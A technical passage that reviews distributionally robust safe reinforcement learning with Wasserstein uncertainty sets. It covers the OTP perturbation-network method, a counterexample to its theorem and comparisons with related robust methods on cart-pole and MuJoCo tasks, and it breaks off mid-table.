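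An average limit is therefore more cautious when a machine occasionally gets into a position where small disturbances have large effects. The state-conservative method that Kuang and colleagues published in 2022 instead uses a separate limit for each state.

If the next state is certain, the average covers only one outcome, so a shift function cannot shift one outcome more in exchange for shifting another less. This is true at every state and action in the five OTP tasks. In training, Queeney and colleagues average over recorded transitions from many states and actions, which restores the trade-off but goes beyond the constraint in the theorem.

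### Where a shift function falls short

The last step of the proof has a flaw. Blanchet and Murthy prove complementary slackness for the optimal *coupling*, which may split the probability at one nominal next state between several destinations if they are equally good at the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The function g\* has to choose one of them, and the average transport cost of that choice is not guaranteed to equal the radius, or even stay within it.

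The following example, which is in neither paper, shows that the theorem itself can fail, not just its proof. Suppose the nominal next state is always 0. The safety value is 1 for states at or above 1 and 0 for states below 1, the transport cost is the absolute distance, and the radius is 0.5.

| Change to the next state | Average transport cost | Expected safety value | Within the radius? |
|---|---|---|---|
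| Stay at 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Move to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Move to 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Move to 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The worst distribution in the set has an expected safety value of 0.5. A function must move all of the probability at 0 to one place, and every permitted place has a value of 0. Both assumptions hold, since the value function takes the higher value at its jump and the coupling in the last row is optimal. The theorem nevertheless implies that the robust target equals the ordinary one.

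The dual problem gives the correct answer, 0.5. The upper bound is 0.5λ plus the larger of 0 and 1 − λ, which is lowest at λ = 1. At this λ, staying at 0 and moving to 1 are equally good. If g\* stays, its transport cost is 0 and complementary slackness fails. If it moves, its transport cost is 1, twice the radius.

When they calculate worst-case probabilities, Blanchet and Murthy note that a nominal distribution with point masses (individual outcomes that have positive probability) may require a random choice between staying and moving. Their formula gives a 0.5 probability of moving here. Queeney and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that a deterministic function describes the optimal coupling, but the paper supports this only when almost every nominal next state has a unique best destination.

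The step in the proof can fail even when the theorem's conclusion is correct. For example, if the value has slope 1 everywhere and the transport cost is the absolute distance, all shifts in the harmful direction are equally optimal at λ = 1. A shift by the radius attains the worst case, but a g\* that shifts the state by 100 also satisfies the proof's conditions.

A continuous value function, such as a neural network, doesn't help either. If the jump at 1 becomes a steep ramp from 0.9 to 1, the worst distribution still moves half of the probability to 1, and a function limited to a shift of 0.5 still can't reach the ramp.

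Using a shift function can underestimate the worst case but never overestimate it, because every shift function within the limit produces a distribution in the uncertainty set. When the worst case is underestimated, the target for the safety cost is too low and the target for the reward is too high. The gap can be almost as large as the whole range of the value function. With a radius of 0.99 in the example, the worst case is 0.99, but the most harmful shift function still gives 0.

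### What closes the gap

The most direct repair is to make the shift random. Gao and Kleywegt show, for Wasserstein distances on Euclidean space, that if a worst-case distribution exists, one can be built by choosing between two shift functions with fixed probabilities. For OTP, this would mean learning two shifts for the safety cost instead of one, along with the probability of using each.

A random shift matters less when the nominal distribution has many outcomes. For N equally likely next states, Gao and Kleywegt prove that at most one has to be divided between two destinations. Suppose the cart's next position is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability, positions from 1 upwards are unsafe, and the radius is 0.1 in absolute distance. The worst distribution is found by moving the positions nearest to 1 first. Moving 0.9 and 0.8 to 1 uses 0.075 of the radius, and the remaining 0.025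 is enough to move a quarter of the probability at 0.6. The probability of an unsafe position is then 0.5625. A function must send each position to a single destination, so it leaves 0.6 in place and the probability is 0.5. In general, sending the divided state entirely to the destination that uses less of the radius loses at most the range of the value function divided by N.

If the nominal distribution has no point masses, a function can decide which next states to move without choosing at random, because it can use small differences between them. For example, if the next position is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsafe zone begins at 1, and the radius is 0.02, the worst case moves every position above 0.8 into the unsafe zone. This raises the probability of an unsafe position from 0 to 20%, the same as if the unsafe zone began at 0.8.

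Blanchet and Murthy prove this equivalence for worst-case probabilities in general, provided that outcomes exactly at the critical distance have zero probability. In an insurance example, they show that a company's worst-case probability of ruin equals the probability of ruin under the nominal model for a company with less starting capital. Keeping the probability of ruin below 1% required a starting capital of about 60 under the nominal model and about 200 in the worst case.

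For other value functions, one can combine the two-function result with Lyapunov's convexity theorem. The theorem lets one split a distribution without point masses into two parts, apply one function to each, and get the same expected value and average transport cost as with the coin. Adding a little noise to a deterministic simulator would therefore restore the conclusion of the OTP theorem, but the worst-case function might then treat almost identical next states very differently, which would make it hard for a neural network to learn.

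The shape of the value function can also make it unnecessary to choose randomly between destinations. Gao and Kleywegt show that a function assigning each next state a single destination is enough if the state space and transport cost are convex and the value function is concave, meaning its slope never increases. The average of two destinations is then at least as harmful as choosing randomly between them, and has no higher transport cost. For the reward, where the worst case is a minimum, the value function must be convex instead. There is no reason to expect a trained neural network to have either shape over its whole range.

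A small radius helps more in practice. With squared distance, a smooth value function has a unique best destination if its slope changes by less than 2λ per unit of movement. The transport penalty λ rises as the radius shrinks, and it is 50 for a slope of 2 and the OTP experiments' radius of 0.0004. Two destinations could then be equally good only if the slope changed by at least 100 per unit somewhere, enough to double it over a shift of 0.02. A deterministic shift is therefore likely to give the right answer where the safety value is reasonably smooth.

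The edge of the permitted stretch is a likely exception. The safety cost jumps there, so the true safety value can jump too. Suppose the nominal next position is certain and lies 0.03 short of the edge, the safety value is flat on each side and rises by 1 at the edge, and the transport cost is the squared distance. With a radius of 0.0004, a function can shift the cart by at most 0.02, which isn't enough to reach the edge. The worst distribution moves 0.0004/0.0009, or about 44%, of the probability to the edge and raises the expected safety value by 0.44. If the nominal position is 0.1 from the edge, the rise is only 0.04.

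These errors are small compared with discounted safety values, which can approach 100, and they arise only near the edge. However, they are largest where the agent most needs an accurate warning. Averaging the transport cost over many recorded transitions reduces the errors, because a cart 0.03 short of the edge can then move the full 0.03 if other next states move less.

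## Training with learned perturbation networks

The agent already has a policy network, which chooses actions, and two *critics*, which estimate the Q functions for reward and for safety cost. OTP adds two *perturbation networks*, which approximate the two shift functions, and trains them alongside the agent. One outputs shifts that lower the reward value of the next state, and the other outputs shifts that raise its safety cost value.

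### The training loop

Training repeats six steps:

1. The agent acts in the nominal environment with its current policy, and the algorithm stores each transition in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of 256 stored transitions.
3. It adjusts both perturbation networks by a gradient step.
4. It applies both networks to each transition in the batch, which gives one virtual transition for reward and one for safety cost.
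5. It computes the robust Bellman targets from the virtual transitions and moves the critics towards them.
6. It updates the policy using the critics.

Queeney and colleagues make one such update per environment step, and each training run lasts a million environment steps. Only steps 3 and 4 of the update are new, so OTP can be added to many existing safe learning algorithms.

The replay buffer stores the original transitions. The algorithm recomputes the shift each time it draws a transition, and the result may differ from the previous one because the critics and perturbation networks have changed. The recorded reward and safety cost stay the same because they belong to the state and action before the shift. If a shift moves the cart outside the permitted stretch, the unsafe step therefore affects the target only through the safety value of the shifted state.

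### What the perturbation networks learn

The theorem has a separate shift function for each state and action. In OTP, one network covers them all by taking the state s, the action a and the recorded next state ŝ′ as inputs. Its output δ has one number per coordinate, and the shifted next state is

$$g_\delta(s,a,\hat s')=s+(\hat s'-s)\,\big(1+\delta(s,a,\hat s')\big)$$

where the multiplication applies to each coordinate separately. An output of 0.02 lengthens the recorded movement in that coordinate by 2%, and an output of −0.02 shortens it by 2%. Under the percentage-based transport cost, the cost of a shift is simply the average of the squared outputs, ‖δ‖²/n for a state with n coordinates.

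The two networks solve

$$\delta_r:\ \min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[V_r(g_\delta(s,a,\hat s'))\big]\qquad \delta_c:\ \max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[V_c(g_\delta(s,a,\hat s'))\big]$$

$$\text{each subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\|\delta(s,a,\hat s')\|^2\Big]\le \varepsilon_\delta^2$$

where 𝒟 is the replay buffer and ε_δ is the typical size of a shift, 0.02 in the experiments. The algorithm handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, much as the duality argument did. For the safety cost, it uses

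$$L_c=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[V_c(g_\delta)\big]-\lambda_c\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\tfrac{1}{n}\|\delta\|^2\big]-\varepsilon_\delta^2\Big)$$

One gradient step changes the network's weights to raise L_c. Another raises the multiplier λ_c if the average shift is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average is below the limit. The reward network has its own multiplier and uses the opposite signs.

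A short calculation shows which shifts this rewards. Over such a small distance, the safety value is usually close to linear. If vᵢ is its slope in coordinate i, the best output for a given multiplier is

$$\delta_i=\frac{n\,v_i\,(\hat s'_i-s_i)}{2\lambda_c}$$

The network should therefore change a coordinate most when the safety value is sensitive to it and the coordinate is already moving fast.

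### One transition through an update

This example uses invented numbers and only two coordinates, the cart's position and the pole's angle from upright. The agent pushes the cart from 1.00 to 1.10 metres, and the pole swings from 0.20 to 0.15 radians. The step earns a reward of 0.9 and has no safety cost. The critics assign the recorded next state a reward value of 80 and a safety value of 8.

Near this next state, the safety value rises by 100 per metre and 100 per radian. The reward value falls by 50 per metre and 200 per radian. If both multipliers are 500, the formula gives the outputs in the table.

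| | Position | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded next state | 1.100 | 0.1500 |
| Output of the safety cost network | +2% | −1% |
| Virtual next state for safety cost | 1.102 | 0.1505 |
| Output of the reward network | +1% | −2% |
| Virtual next state for reward | 1.101 | 0.1510 |

The safety cost network mainly moves the cart further along the track, while the reward network mainly slows the pole's return to upright. Each shift has a transport cost of (0.02² + 0.01²)/2 = 0.00025. This is below the limit of 0.0004 on the average, so other transitions in the buffer can have larger shifts.

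The safety value rises by 0.002 × 100 + 0.0005 × 100 = 0.25, and the reward value falls by 0.001 × 50 + 0.001 × 200 = 0.25. The Bellman targets are

$$y_r=0.9+0.99\times 79.75=79.85\qquad y_c=0+0.99\times 8.25=8.17$$

Without the shifts, the targets would be 80.1 and 7.92. If the safety critic's current estimate for this state and push is 7.5, its error relative to the shifted target is 0.67. The algorithm averages the squared errors over the batch and takes a small gradient step to reduce them. To keep the targets from changing too quickly, it computes them with copies of the critics that move 0.5% of the way towards the current critics at each update.

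Small rises in the safety value can add up, because the safety value of the next state already includes the rises at later steps. For a fixed policy, the robust safety value is the ordinary one plus the discounted sum of all the rises along an undisturbed episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rise of 0.25 at only one step in ten adds about 2.5. A limit of 10% unsafe steps corresponds to a discounted safety cost of 10, so the rises amount to a quarter of the limit.

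### Two ways to update the policy

The policy update favors actions with a high robust Q value for reward while keeping the average robust Q value for safety cost within the budget. In their main experiments, Queeney and colleagues use *Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization* (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021. At each update, CRPO estimates the safety cost from the batch, then works only on raising reward if the estimate is within the budget and only on lowering safety cost if it isn't.

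Suppose the ordinary critic estimates the average discounted safety cost at 8.4, the shifts add 2.5, and the limit is 10. An ordinary agent would continue to raise reward, but an agent trained with OTP has an estimate of 10.9, so it lowers its safety cost instead. It goes back to raising reward only when the ordinary estimate is below about 7.5, which corresponds to 75 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The shifts therefore create a safety margin, which is wider where small disturbances matter more.

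The experiments update the policy with *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization*, a general reinforcement learning method. The algorithm samples 20 actions in each state, gives more weight to those with better Q values, and moves the policy towards the weighted actions. It also limits how far the policy can change in one update, to keep the policy from fitting errors in the critics. The next table shows three possible pushes in the state from the example. The last two columns apply to the Lagrangian alternative.

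| Push | Robust Q, reward | Robust Q, safety cost | Reward minus 0.5 × safety cost | Reward minus 1 × safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 78.0 | 6.0 | 75.00 | 72.0 |
| Medium | 79.9 | 8.2 | 75.80 | 71.7 |
| Hard | 81.0 | 9.5 | 76.25 | 71.5 |

The stronger perturbation gets the most weight when CRPO is raising reward, and the weaker one does when CRPO is lowering safety cost. CRPO chooses between these goals based on the whole batch, so an update that lowers safety cost also changes the policy in states far from any danger.

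A *Lagrangian* update combines the two aims by subtracting a penalty for safety cost from the reward:

$$\min_{\mu\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]-\mu\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]-B\Big)$$

The penalty μ rises while the estimated safety cost exceeds the budget and falls while it is below the budget. In the table, the hard push is best at a penalty of 0.5 and the gentle push at 1.

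This penalty changes slowly because Queeney and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.000005. If the estimate stays one unit over the limit, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 takes about 100,000 updates, a tenth of the training run, and the agent may keep breaking the limit during that time. With OTP, policies met the limit in the nominal environment 91% of the time during training under the Lagrangian update and 98% under CRPO. Queeney and colleagues therefore suggest CRPO when safety also matters during training.

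The gap that Ma and colleagues found between the penalised robust problem and the original can also affect the Lagrangian update. CRPO avoids this gap because it doesn't use a penalty.

Either update also works for the milder robust problem, which applies the worst case only to the safety cost. In the preprint, Queeney and colleagues note that an ordinary or even optimistic estimate of reward would encourage exploration. Such an estimate would also make the reward perturbation network unnecessary.

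### Settings and training time

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers, perturbation networks | 2 layers of 64 units |
| Hidden layers, policy and critics | 3 layers of 256 units |
| Typical size of a shift, ε_δ | 2% |
| Largest output per coordinate | 4% in either direction |
| Learning rate, all networks | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate, multipliers for the shifts | 0.01 |

The perturbation networks are small, each with about 4,100 weights between its hidden layers, compared with about 131,000 in a critic. Their updates still add some computation, because the algorithm has to trace the effect of each shift through a critic. Training one algorithm on one task took about a day on a single graphics processor for all five repetitions together. Queeney and colleagues hadn't optimised the code for speed. They give the same figure for every algorithm they compare, so it doesn't show how much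 time OTP adds.

The two versions of the paper describe the 2% differently. The preprint limits the average magnitude of the outputs, whereas the journal version, which Queeney and colleagues published in April 2024, limits their average square. If half of the outputs were 4% and the rest zero, the average magnitude would be 2%, but the average square would be 0.0008, twice the radius. Both versions report the same main results, so probably only the description changed, not the method.

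### One radius for the whole replay buffer

The theorem gives each state-action pair its own radius, but training applies one limit to all the transitions in the replay buffer together. Queeney and colleagues note in the preprint that this effectively lets the radius differ between state-action pairs.

Suppose the state has one coordinate, and the buffer contains equal numbers of transitions near the edge of the permitted stretch and in the middle of the track. A 1% shift raises the safety value by 0.1 near the edge and by 0.02 in the middle.

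| Place | Shift with a separate limit for each transition | Shift with a shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Near the edge | 2% | 2.8% |
| Middle of the track | 2% | 0.6% |

The shared limit produces an average rise of 0.144 instead of 0.12, but it doesn't prepare the agent for a 2% disturbance everywhere. In the middle of the track, the agent has trained against disturbances less than a third that size.

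The shared limit also breaks rectangularity, since a larger shift in one state leaves less room for shifts in others. Treating the size of the shift in each state as a separate radius would restore rectangularity in theory, but these sizes differ between the reward network and the safety cost network, and they depend on the critics, the policy and the contents of the buffer, which all change during training. The proof that repeated robust updates converge to a single answer assumes a fixed uncertainty set.

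The 4% cap limits how uneven the shifts can become. A transition with every coordinate at the cap has a transport cost of 0.0016, four times the radius, so at most a quarter of the transitions can be shifted that far if the average is to stay within the radius.

Queeney and colleagues point out that clipping could enforce the limit more strictly, at every state and action. In tasks without randomness, it would be enough to scale down any output whose squared coordinates average more than 0.0004. Some coordinates could still shift more than others, but small shifts at some states could no longer offset shifts above the limit at others.

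### An imperfect search for the worst shift

The theorem assumes the worst possible shift, but the perturbation networks only approximate it. They are trained with one gradient step per update, while the critics used to determine the worst shift are also changing. A small network must also produce perturbations for every state, and it receives little training on states that rarely appear in the buffer.

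A poorly trained perturbation network makes the agent less robust than one would expect from the radius, and checking the size of the shifts won't detect the problem. In the example above, outputs of +2% for position and −1% for angle raise the safety value by 0.25. Outputs of +1% and +2% have the same transport cost, but their effects cancel and the safety value doesn't change. The agent would then learn from the ordinary target, even though the average shift size looked correct.

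A direct check would be to search for the worst shift of each of some recorded transitions separately and compare the resulting safety values with those from the network. Queeney and colleagues don't report this comparison. They show that the trained agents are safer in altered simulators, which is good evidence that the shifts are useful but doesn't establish that they are close to the worst case.

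The multipliers are another source of error. In the example, the multiplier had to be about 500 to keep the shifts near 2%. With the 4% cap, the average transport cost can exceed the limit by at most 0.0012. At a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient steps from zero would raise the multiplier by at most 12 over a million updates, leaving many shifts at the cap. An optimiser that adjusts its step sizes, such as Adam, could reach 500 in about 50,000 updates. The paper doesn't specify the optimiser or the starting value, or report the average size of the shifts during training. The agents may therefore have trained against shifts somewhat larger than 2%.

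### When the shifts are too large

Queeney and colleagues argue that exceeding the limit isn't a safety problem because it "will only lead to additional robustness". They are right if the networks find the worst shifts, since a larger uncertainty set contains the smaller one. The argument doesn't apply to a network that shifts as far as the limit allows but in harmless directions.

Extra robustness also reduces reward. In the example, the shifts added 2.5 to the discounted safety cost and allowed 75 unsafe steps per episode. Shifts twice as large would add about 5 and allow 50. Unless the agent found a way of moving that made disturbances matter less, shifts four times as large would reach the limit of 10 on their own. CRPO would then lower safety cost at every update and never raise reward. The agent could end up keeping the cart in the middle of the track and letting the pole hang, which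 is safe but doesn't accomplish the task.

Errors in the critics also make the agent more cautious than it needs to be. The safety cost network selects states with high estimated safety values, some of which are too high. The reward network likewise tends to select states whose reward value the critic underestimates. These errors are probably limited at the experiments' settings, because a shifted state differs from a recorded one by at most 4% of a single step's movement.

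### Shifted states that no machine could reach

Queeney and colleagues describe the shifted transitions as plausible. Each coordinate usually is plausible on its own, because it moves in the recorded direction and covers 96% to 104% of the recorded distance, but the algorithm doesn't check whether the coordinates are plausible in combination.

Many simulators, for instance, record an angle as its cosine and sine, whose squares must add up to 1. If the pole swings from 0.20 to 0.15 radians, and the network increases the change in the cosine by 4% and reduces the change in the sine by 4%, the squares add up to 1.0013, so no angle has that cosine and sine. In a walking robot, changing the joints and the height of the body separately could put a foot slightly below the floor.

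The critics still return values for such states, although they were never trained on data from them. If the values are reasonable, the agent learns to handle a disturbance that can't happen and loses some reward as a result. More seriously, an impossible shift uses up part of the shared limit. If it has the highest estimated safety value, the network will choose it over a realistic shift, and the agent will get less practice against disturbances it could meet.

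## Other ways to compute worst-case transitions

OTP's perturbation networks can output physically impossible next states, and a poorly trained network can miss the worst shift. Researchers have developed other methods, both before and after OTP. Some change a simulator so that the transitions stay physically possible, and others calculate the worst case directly instead of training a network to find it.

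### Changing the simulator's physics

In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) also began by training neural networks to act as the worst-case transition model. For a cart and pole, the networks changed the pole's angle without giving it any rotation speed. The problem was worse on robots with more joints. OTP's 4% cap leaves less room for such errors.

Abdullah and colleagues therefore searched over the simulator's physical parameters, such as pole length, torso density and ground friction. Their method looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst parameters:

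$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi}\ J(\theta,\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[W_2^2\big(p_{\phi}(\cdot|s,a),\,p_{\phi_0}(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, φ for the physical parameters, φ₀ for their nominal values and J for the expected return. W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, and the constraint limits the average of its square over many states and actions.

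One set of parameters governs the whole episode, so the uncertainty set isn't rectangular. This removes one source of excess caution, but the algorithm has to run whole episodes to evaluate each choice of parameters.

To find the worst parameters, Abdullah and colleagues approximate the constraint near φ₀. The average squared distance is zero at φ₀ and can't be negative, so for small changes it is roughly ½(φ − φ₀)ᵀH(φ − φ₀), where the matrix H measures how strongly the next states respond to each parameter. If g is the slope of the return with respect to the parameters, and the return is close to linear, the worst parameters are

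$$\phi=\phi_0-\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g$$

Suppose only the pole length varies, from a nominal value of 1.00, and changing it by 0.1 moves the next state by 0.05. The squared distance is then 0.25(φ − 1)², so H is 0.5. With a radius of 0.01, the permitted lengths run from 0.8 to 1.2. If the return rises with length, the formula gives 0.8. With several parameters, the largest changes are to those that lower the return a lot while moving the next state only a little.

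A simulator usually doesn't provide g or H, so the algorithm estimates them by *zero-order optimisation*, which uses only the outcomes of simulator runs. It adds random noise ξ with standard deviation σ to the parameters, runs the policy, and averages ξ times the return:

$$g\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\xi\,J(\theta,\phi+\xi)\big]$$

If longer poles bring higher returns, positive values of ξ yield higher returns than negative ones, so the average is positive. A similar formula gives H, which the algorithm needs to estimate only once, before training.

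Training alternates between searching for the simulator parameters that are worst for the current policy and improving the policy on 5,000 to 10,000 steps collected under those parameters. Unlike in OTP, the agent acts in the worst-case environment, so the method needs a simulator with adjustable physics and covers only disturbances that correspond to one of the simulator's parameters.

The search is also unreliable when the return is lower on both sides of the nominal value. For example, a policy trained at length 1.00 may do worse at both 0.8 and 1.2. The slope at 1.00 is then close to zero, so noise in the estimate determines which end the search picks. Later rounds may pick the other end, but Abdullah and colleagues don't prove that the alternation converges.

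Their way of measuring the radius is also a concern, because they average the distance over states that an agent visits when acting at random. A two-legged robot that moves at random soon falls over, so this average may be a poor measure of how much a change in friction affects a robot in mid-stride.

### What the 2019 experiments found

Abdullah and colleagues tested their method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used for robot control. They compared it with two ordinary reinforcement learning methods, including *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), and with two adversarial methods, one that applies forces to the robot and one that overrides some of the agent's actions. Each measurement was the average total reward over 20 episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

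On the cart and pole, they varied the pole length from 0.3 to 3.0, deliberately going outside the uncertainty set, and their method had the highest returns. It also did best on a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker when they varied the torso density around a reference value of 1,750, though robustness lowered the maximum return on these two robots. Raising the radius, for example from 0.005 to 0.03 on a simulated cheetah, widened the range of physical conditions in which the agent did well.

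The most demanding test varied every physical parameter at once, across 1,000 randomly altered versions of each robot. During training, the search could change only the torso density and friction.

| Robot | Parameters varied in the test | Returns with PPO | Returns with the robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | mostly around 1,000 | mostly around 3,000 |
| Cheetah | 21 | spread almost evenly | mostly around 4,500 |

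When the search could change all 11 or 21 parameters during training, returns rose further. The gains are large, but the only comparison is with an agent that had no robust training. Abdullah and colleagues argue that following a gradient is more efficient than sampling simulators at random when there are many parameters. They couldn't test this against the sampling method they had in mind because its code wasn't public. The experiments also measured only reward, so they don't show whether the robust agents were safer.

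### Solving for each shifted state

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang and colleagues, 2020) shifts the next states and keeps the simulator's physics fixed, as OTP later did. Its uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the nominal one. A duality result from Blanchet and Murthy turns the search over these distributions into a search over shifted states. The algorithm calculates a new shift for each transition by gradient steps, whereas OTP trains networks to produce the shifts.

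In their version of the problem, the agent minimises a task cost, so the worst next state is the one with the highest expected future cost. Let u be the critic's estimate of this cost, y the recorded next state and z the shifted one. With half the squared distance as the transport cost, the algorithm looks for the z that maximises

$$u(z)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|z-y\|^2$$

At the maximum, the gradient with respect to z is zero, which gives

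$$\nabla u(z)-\lambda(z-y)=0\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad z=y+\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla u(z)$$

The shift points in the direction in which the task cost rises. If u rises by 2 per unit and λ is 5, the best shift is 0.4, which raises the task cost by 0.8 and incurs a transport penalty of 0.4.

The closed form printed in the paper, z = y − ∇u(y)/λ, has a minus sign where there should be a plus. In the example, it would move the next state by −0.4, which lowers the task cost by 0.8. An agent trained on such shifts would learn to handle dynamics easier than those of the nominal environment. The printed formula also takes the slope at y instead of z, which makes little difference when the slope changes slowly. The paper's gradient step for z has the correct sign, so the sign error affects only the closed form, which replaces the gradient steps.

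The update of λ also seems to have a sign error. The algorithm should choose λ to minimise the dual objective, whose slope is the radius minus the average transport cost of the shifts. If the radius is 3 and the average transport cost is 4.5, the slope is −1.5, so minimising means raising λ, which makes the shifts smaller. The printed rule adds a multiple of the slope, so it lowers λ and lets the shifts grow. Both errors may be only in the paper, since the experiment code could have used the right signs.

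The method is sounder than OTP in one respect. Its learning target includes the whole dual expression, which is λ times the radius plus the value after the transport penalty. If the algorithm finds the best z, this expression can't fall below the true worst case, even where a single shift can't reproduce that worst case. But gradient steps don't always find the best z. Where the critic is flat around the recorded state, its gradient is zero and the search doesn't move, even if the critic's value drops steeply a little further away.

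### One test on a cart and pole

Hou and colleagues tested the algorithm on one task, pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole from falling. They trained a robust agent and an ordinary one under the standard physics, then ran each 100 times in every altered environment. These environments varied in the strength of the push (default 10) and the mass of the pole (default 0.1).

When the push was close to its default strength, the two agents did equally well. With a push of about 100, the robust agent kept the pole up longer. With a heavier pole, it did no better than the other agent, and both failed abruptly once the mass exceeded about 1.25. Hou and colleagues conclude that pole mass is probably a poor choice for testing robustness, but a simpler reading is that the method didn't help against this change.

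The set-up makes even the favourable result hard to interpret. For each transition, Hou and colleagues started the search for z from a shift they had designed by hand from the dynamics of the task. This shift raised the cart's speed by 0.59 and the speed of the pole's tip by 2.94, and its transport cost of 4.5 is well above the radius of 3. The algorithm as printed then takes one gradient step for z and one for λ, which starts at 5. Unless the learning rates were large, the shifted states stayed close to where they began, so the agent's robustness may come more from the designed shift than from the search. Designing the shift also requires knowledge of the physics, which the method was meant not to need.

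### Replacing the search with a slope penalty

For small shifts, one can skip the search. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (Kuang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) lets each coordinate of the next state move by at most ε, independently of the others, so the permitted next states form a small box around the recorded one.

Inside a small box, the value function is close to linear. If it has slope vᵢ in coordinate i, a shift of xᵢ changes the value by vᵢxᵢ. The most harmful choice moves every coordinate by the full ε against its slope and lowers the value by ε|vᵢ|. Adding up the coordinates gives

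$$\min_{s'\ \text{in the box}}V(s')\approx V(s)-\varepsilon\sum_i|v_i|=V(s)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla V(s)\|_1$$

where s is the recorded next state. The sum of the absolute slopes is the *1-norm* of the gradient. Suppose the next state has a value of 80 and slopes of 30 and −50 in its two coordinates. With ε = 0.005, the worst corner of the box lowers the first coordinate by 0.005 and raises the second by 0.005. The value there is about 80 − 0.005 × 80 = 79.6. If the step earned a reward of 0.9, the target falls from 80.1 to 0.9 + 0.99 × 79.6 = 79.70.

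The calculation needs one extra gradient of the critic, but no adversary, perturbation network or adjustable simulator. Kuang and colleagues emphasise this last point, because some disturbances, such as wear and aerodynamic effects, are hard to model in a simulator. On their hardware, the calculation increased the time for 1,000 training steps by 32%, from 17 seconds to about 23.

The penalty depends only on the slope at the recorded state, so it misses sudden changes nearby. If the value stays at 80 for the next 0.003 units and then drops to 60, the slope and the penalty are both zero, although the worst value in the box is 60. Kuang and colleagues plotted a trained critic around a randomly chosen state and found it nearly linear at this scale. This supports using the penalty for smooth walking tasks, but less so for a safety cost that jumps at the edge of a permitted zone.

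They also state that their problem is the same as the robust problem with a Wasserstein set when transitions are deterministic. This is true if every alternative model is also deterministic. Otherwise, the Wasserstein set allows rare long jumps that the box excludes.

The slope penalty lowers the critic's target and also enters the policy update, where it steers the agent away from states whose value would drop sharply after a small disturbance. When Kuang and colleagues removed the penalty from either the target or the update, the agents became less robust.

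### How the shifts differ

The choice of transport cost affects which next state a method treats as the worst case. Suppose the next state is the same as before, with slopes of 30 and −50, and that the first coordinate moved by 0.10 during the step and the second by 0.01. The table compares the box, a limit on straight-line distance like the one Hou and colleagues use, and OTP's percentage-based cost. The straight-line shift is as long as the shift to the corner of the box, and the OTP shift has a typical size of 2%.

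| Limit on the shift | Shift in first coordinate | Shift in second coordinate | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −0.0050 | +0.0050 | 0.40 |
| Straight-line distance | −0.0036 | +0.0061 | 0.41 |
| Percentage-based | −0.0028 | +0.00005 | 0.09 |

The box limit uses only the sign of each slope, while the straight-line limit changes the coordinate with the steeper slope more. The value is most sensitive to the second coordinate, but OTP leaves it almost unchanged because that coordinate barely moved in the recorded transition. How far the value falls depends on the chosen limits, so only the directions of the perturbations can be compared.

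### Comparisons with three rivals

Kuang and colleagues added their penalty to *soft actor-critic*, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and tested it on a double pendulum, a hopper, a two-legged walker and a cheetah. They trained five agents per task from different random seeds, then changed the mass or friction and evaluated four late versions of each agent for eight episodes each. Each point in their results is therefore an average over 160 episodes.

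Agents trained with the penalty were more robust than those trained with ordinary soft actor-critic and performed about as well in the nominal environment. When Kuang and colleagues randomly varied mass and friction around their usual values, the penalty shifted the returns towards the high end. The exception was the double pendulum, where the two methods had similar returns because only extreme changes in physics affected either of them.

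In action-robust training, an adversary replaced the agent's action with 10% probability. The slope penalty gave higher average returns than this method in most tasks. The adversary also lowered performance during training on several tasks, even though the environment's physics hadn't changed.

Kuang and colleagues tested domain randomization by training one set of agents with random masses and another with random friction. Each set coped well with the change it had met in training but poorly with the other, while the agents with the slope penalty coped with both. This shows the risk of randomizing the wrong parameter, but it doesn't show that the penalty beats domain randomization in general, because they didn't train agents with random mass and friction together, which an engineer with an adjustable simulator would probably do.

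The method's main setting is the box size, ε. Kuang and colleagues chose ε = 0.005 by trying several values on the hopper, then used it for all four tasks, so the other three are a fairer test. They measured each coordinate in units of its standard deviation in earlier training data, which makes 0.005 a very small shift. Results changed little between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.01 or more, the agents could learn worse policies that did badly even in the altered environments they were meant to handle. As a starting point, they suggest a penalty of about 0.5% of the value, as in the example above.

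### When the worst case changes with the policy

Work on Wasserstein sets since OTP includes *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026), which studies a difficulty in *policy gradient* methods. These methods improve a policy by following the slope of its return with respect to its weights. In a robust problem, changing the weights can also change which transition model is the worst, and the return then has a kink, where its slope is undefined.

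Suppose that two next-state distributions, A and B, are equally bad for the current policy, and that θ is a single policy weight.

| Change in θ | Expected value under A | Expected value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 75.7 |
| 0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
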